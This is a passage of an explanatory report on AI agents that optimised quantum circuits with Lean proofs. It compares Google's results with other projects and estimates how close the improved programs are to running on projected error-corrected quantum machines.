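The ecdsa.fail entrants, Gu and colleagues, and Crichigno and Flammia had all shown by October, before Google, that AI agents can improve substantially on experts' quantum circuits. Using Lean in such a search wasn't entirely new either, since Claude had used it to prove its formula for divsteps. The wiki also has a parallel in Crichigno and Flammia's project, where later agents built on the code and notes of earlier ones. Their best encoding for the 225-site lattice came from six submissions in a row, each adding one idea.

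Shirobokov and colleagues make a narrower claim, that high-throughput checking of quantum programs written by language models had been restricted to circuits an ordinary computer can simulate. They cite the elliptic-curve estimates and Crichigno and Flammia. The claim is right for the elliptic-curve estimates but a little too strong for Crichigno and Flammia, whose 225-qubit encoding could be checked by counting conflicts between strings, without simulation. AlphaTensor-Quantum had also checked circuits of up to 60 qubits by algebra, though without a language model. These systems all had a special structure that made an exact or sampled check quick.

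Google's agents worked without that restriction. They could change the algorithm, its approximations and its gates together, in programs that rely on interference throughout, but also had to prove that the whole result was correct and that its resource use was bounded. None of the other projects did this. ForShor also proves an algorithm correct at sizes that nobody can simulate, but its entrants choose among ways to multiply within a fixed design. The fusion circuit is the best evidence that the extra freedom helped, because its main improvement spans components that a test could have scored separately.

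The size of the gains is a poor way to rank the systems because their baselines differ. The ecdsa.fail entrants halved the Toffolis in a circuit that specialists had optimised that same year, while Google's 290-fold reduction is relative to an arcsin routine from 2018. The tasks differ too. Of Google's five, only arcsin is the kind of task that Gu and colleagues' evaluator could score from start to finish, and none is comparable to their two best-documented circuits, which are for point addition and Reed–Solomon decoding. Until different systems work on the same task with the same baseline and computing budget, we can't tell from these figures whether Gemini or Claude is better at designing circuits, or whether proofs lead to better designs than tests.

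## How much closer does this bring useful quantum computing?

A better circuit helps only once a machine can run it. Shirobokov and colleagues compare their results with three projected sizes of error-corrected machine.

| Machine | Logical qubits | Steps | Reliable operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | about 100 | about 10⁴ | about 10⁶ |
| Medium-term | about 10³ | about 10⁹ | about 10¹² |
| Application-scale | about 10⁴ | about 10¹¹ | about 10¹⁵ |

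An operation here means keeping one logical qubit reliable for one step, so the last column is the product of the two before it. Google assumes one T gate per step for the two larger machines, so Q·T is on the same scale as the operation counts.

The early machine is the "megaquop" machine, which *Beyond NISQ* (Preskill, 2025) described as the next stage for the field. Preskill, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, guessed that it might need tens of thousands of good physical qubits, and gave no date. The medium-term figures combine an earlier definition by Craig Gidney and others with estimates from *A Denser Planar Surface Code*.

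For the application-scale machine, Google again cites Preskill, who called it "a rather distant goal" but didn't give its size. The numbers come from *Assessing requirements to scale to practical quantum advantage* (Beverland and colleagues, 2022), which estimated the resources for three applications using assumed qubit properties. This row therefore describes what useful programs need, and no company has promised to build such a machine by a certain year. The fusion and photochemistry simulations fit this size, as expected, because Google lists them among its examples for it.

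### Where the five programs fall

The fusion and photochemistry programs improved the most. Google puts the application-scale limit between 3 × 10¹⁰ and 3 × 10¹¹ T gates. Both baselines needed more than 8 × 10¹¹, which is above that range, and both new circuits need about 10¹¹, within it.

The enzyme program was already within reach of a medium-term machine, which can run between 3 × 10⁸ and 3 × 10⁹ T gates. The agents reduced the program's T-gate count from 2.26 × 10⁹ to 1.31 × 10⁹. It needs 333 logical qubits, and the range for a medium-term machine starts at 500.

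The new arcsin routine might fit on an early machine, since it needs only 100 qubits and 3,698 T gates, compared with 245 qubits for the 2018 version. But calculating an arcsin doesn't require a quantum computer, and the algorithms that use the routine are much larger. The search programs have no fixed size, so they can't be placed on this scale.

The three simulations remain far too large for an early quantum computer. The enzyme program needs about 440,000 times as many operations as such a machine could perform, down from 1.1 million times for the baseline. The fusion program needs 460 million times as many, down from 5.4 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the agents closed about 7% of the gap for the enzyme, 9% for photochemistry and 11% for fusion. Shirobokov and colleagues acknowledge that the programs must improve by several more orders of magnitude to run on early hardware.

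Preskill didn't expect chemistry to be among the first uses of quantum computers, because it usually needs long circuits. He thought simulating materials was more promising, particularly simulating how systems of many interacting qubits change over time.

### How long would the programs run?

If a machine could apply a million T gates a second, one after another, an average fusion run would take about 29 hours. All 500 runs in sequence would take 1.7 years.

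*A Denser Planar Surface Code* describes a common, more cautious model in which a superconducting machine completes one Toffoli every 25 rounds of error correction. At one microsecond per round, that is 40,000 Toffolis a second, or 160,000 T gates a second, counting four per Toffoli.

| Calculation | Baseline at 160,000 T gates a second | New circuit at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme, one run | 3.9 hours | 2.3 hours |
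| Photochemistry, one femtosecond | 58 days | 7.3 days |
| Fusion, average run | 69 days | 7.7 days |
| Fusion, all 500 runs in sequence | 95 years | 10.5 years |

This makes the fusion calculation, which nobody would have started before, one that a large laboratory might consider. Its 500 runs are independent, so ten machines could finish them in about a year. The photochemistry program is harder to divide, because each femtosecond starts from the state the previous one produced. Simulating 100 femtoseconds would take about two years. The enzyme program would finish in an afternoon, though ordinary computers can already solve that model.

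These times are rough. *A Denser Planar Surface Code* says that such simple models are often far off, partly because they ignore Toffolis that a machine can perform in parallel. In its fastest designs, a lookup table uses a Toffoli about every 12 microseconds, and rotations use one in less than about 6. Using a million T gates a second would require a Toffoli every 4 microseconds.

More qubits can buy more speed. For a 54-orbital model of FeMoco, the nitrogen-fixing cluster, the same study estimates these combinations:

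| Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|
| 89,000 | under a month |
| 200,000 | under a day |
| 1.1 million | 1.1 hours |
| 2 million | 48 minutes |

The study finds similar trade-offs for the enzyme, using the circuits that people had designed before the agents started.

It also allows a rough count of the physical qubits the new circuits would need. The distance of an error-correcting code is the smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the logical qubit without detection. A surface-code qubit of distance 25 uses 1,250 physical qubits. At that distance, storing the enzyme program's 333 logical qubits would take about 416,000 physical qubits, and storing the fusion program's 4,338 would take about 5.4 million, before adding any magic-state factories. The study's densest storage could reduce the count for idle qubits by a factor of up to 4.5.

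Distance 25 would be slightly too small for fusion. By the study's formula for storage errors, about one average run in five would fail.

### What machines could do in late 2026

The running times above assume a machine that is both fast and very good at suppressing errors. The best published results for speed and for error suppression come from different machines.

*Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed et al., October 2026) reports results from Quantinuum's Helios, a machine that uses charged atoms as qubits. Helios stored one logical qubit in 73 physical ones, with about five errors per million rounds of checking, though this figure is uncertain because it rests on only three failures in 29,000 trials of 20 rounds each. Increasing the code distance from 3 to 5, and then from 5 to 7, cut the error rate roughly twelvefold each time.

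Superconducting chips are much faster, but error correction has so far helped them less. *Quantum Technologies* (2026) lists a distance-7 memory that used 101 physical qubits and had 1.43 errors per thousand rounds. Each increase in code distance reduced errors by a factor of only 2.14. In another October study, *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026), a few poor qubits on IBM's ibm_phoenix chip considerably reduced the benefit of a larger code.

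This difference greatly affects how many physical qubits a machine needs. The medium-term projection requires an error rate of about one per 10¹² steps. If Quantinuum's twelvefold improvement continued, a distance of 21 would be enough, with about 660 physical qubits per logical qubit. A 2.14-fold improvement would require a distance of 63 and nearly 8,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. *A Denser Planar Surface Code* assumes a superconducting machine with an improvement factor of about 12, which it describes as middle-to-far-term hardware.

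Helios has the opposite problem, because its error checks are slow. Lavasani and colleagues' neural-network decoders work out which errors have occurred in a few hundred microseconds per round, about ten times faster than the checks, so a round must last milliseconds. If each round took one millisecond and each Toffoli gate took 25 rounds, the enzyme calculation would take three months and an average fusion run 21 years. A machine like Helios might need fewer rounds per gate, because it can bring any two qubits together and apply Clifford gates directly to whole logical qubits.

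Storing a qubit is also easier than computing with it. Lavasani and colleagues measured about 70 errors per million two-qubit Clifford gates on pairs of distance-5 logical qubits. Helios has too few qubits to test pairs at distance 7. The tests included no T gates.

*Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) tests whole computations. Its benchmark runs random circuits of rotations and controlled-NOTs, and scores a machine by the number of operations in the largest circuit it runs well enough.

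| Machine | Qubits used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's ibm_boston | 6 physical | 204 |
| Google's Willow | 6 physical | 216 |
| Quantinuum's Helios | 16 physical | 1,504 |
| Quantinuum's Helios | 4 logical | 40 |

Helios scored much lower with logical qubits because encoding them takes many extra operations, and the team chose a small, simple code that suppresses few errors. Larger codes should eventually reverse this. Proctor and colleagues estimate that a FeMoco calculation would require a score of 340 million. Scaling that by the number of T gates gives roughly 110 million for the new enzyme circuit, about 70,000 times Helios's best score.

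They also estimated that past scores had doubled about every 1.4 years for Quantinuum and every 2.1 years for IBM. At those rates, the drop in T gates equals 1.1 to 1.7 years of hardware progress for the enzyme program and 4.5 to 6.7 years for the fusion program. This is only a rough comparison, because machines without error correction can't keep improving at that pace. Even if they did, they couldn't run useful problems until between 2050 and 2070.

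### Why the number of logical qubits can mislead

*Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), a paper by a team from IBM and the University of Chicago, reports an experiment in which the code detected errors and the researchers discarded the affected runs. The remaining runs produced a state whose fidelity, or overlap with the intended state, was at least 0.349. News reports often count logical qubits without explaining what the machine did with them. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, describes this experiment as a computation on 70 error-corrected logical qubits, which makes it sound close to Preskill's early machine.

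In July, IBM announced a circuit that it said performed a calculation beyond ordinary computers. The circuit had 2,415 two-qubit gates and 468 T gates, about an eighth as many T gates as the new arcsin routine. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026) reports that researchers soon used ordinary computers to calculate the exact probabilities of all the circuit's samples.

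Discarding bad runs doesn't work for long programs. If each of a million steps had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a detected error, practically no run would survive. The same limitation applies to the 30 logical qubits that the company Infleqtion encoded in 80 atoms. Ivezic (2026) explains in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* that the company's code can detect errors but can't correct them.

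In November, Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran small algorithms on up to 12 error-corrected logical qubits. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) notes that the researchers used fault-tolerant components but did not show that the whole computation was fault-tolerant.

None of these experiments comes close to a million reliable operations, but Quantinuum's storage error rate is now within a factor of about five of the one per million needed to run that many. Rojas quotes Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who called Quantinuum's result "a significant milestone" and expected useful machines of this type to need fewer than a million physical qubits. Blume-Kohout had worked with Quantinuum researchers on the benchmark study, and was commenting on the hardware, not on Google's new circuits.

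### How have other researchers responded?

By early December 2026, two weeks after the blog post, there was little independent assessment of Google's results. Most of the coverage repeats the announcement. Radar Digital's headline, *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times*, could lead readers to assume a general 290-fold gain, but the figure applies to one arithmetic routine. 凤凰网 includes Google's caution that the work lowers only the resources the algorithms require.

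The researchers who developed the earlier algorithms are among those best qualified to judge the results, but some of them helped write the new paper, so their support isn't independent. Groups outside Google produced the photochemistry baseline and much of the earlier work on the enzyme, but they don't seem to have responded publicly yet. No outside team has reported rerunning the proofs or improving on the new circuits.

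Two weeks is a short time for a review, so the lack of one isn't evidence against the results. Rerunning the proofs would be easy, but a useful review would take longer because someone has to read the specifications and recalculate the baselines. Such a review could settle whether the photochemistry baseline contains an apparent unit error that may have doubled the reported gain.

### Adding the hardware to the specification

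Shirobokov and colleagues want future specifications to cover the error-correcting code, the routing of qubits and the physical layout. The agents could then adapt an algorithm to a particular code, or design the two together. The researchers also suggest giving qubits more weight than T gates for early machines, and counting layers of T gates for machines that can apply many at once.

Gains at this level can be large. *A Denser Planar Surface Code* compares estimates for FeMoco in qubit-hours. Earlier estimates range from 8.5 billion down to 8.6 million, and the study's own is 1.3 million. That last 6.6-fold reduction came largely from better use of the hardware. Most of that work was manual, because automated tools can't yet handle circuits of this size.

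The enzyme circuit shows why the physical layout could change which design is best. Its one-hot registers need many more controlled-NOTs than table lookups do, and Q·T doesn't count those gates. But in the most efficient designs in *A Denser Planar Surface Code*, making magic states, performing lookups, rotating orbitals and moving data all contribute about equally to the total. Much of a lookup consists of controlled-NOTs that act on many qubits at once. If the one-hot circuit needs more of these, its real advantage could be smaller than 2.49-fold.

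The new circuit's advantage could also be larger. The 116 qubits that represent the electrons are idle most of the time, so a machine can keep them in dense storage. The 148 qubits that the agents saved were all workspace, which needs faster, less compact storage. Nobody has yet compiled the circuit for such a machine, so it isn't known which effect is stronger.

Proofs about hardware will also need different assumptions. Lean can check that a layout puts every qubit where a gate needs it, or that a code corrects a certain number of faults. But the chance of failure depends on how often real components fail and whether their errors are related, which researchers have to measure. *A Denser Planar Surface Code* simulated its codes only up to distance 18 and extrapolated to the distances of 20 to 27 that its calculations require. A specification could include a noise model, but any running time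 or error rate proved from it would be only as reliable as the model.
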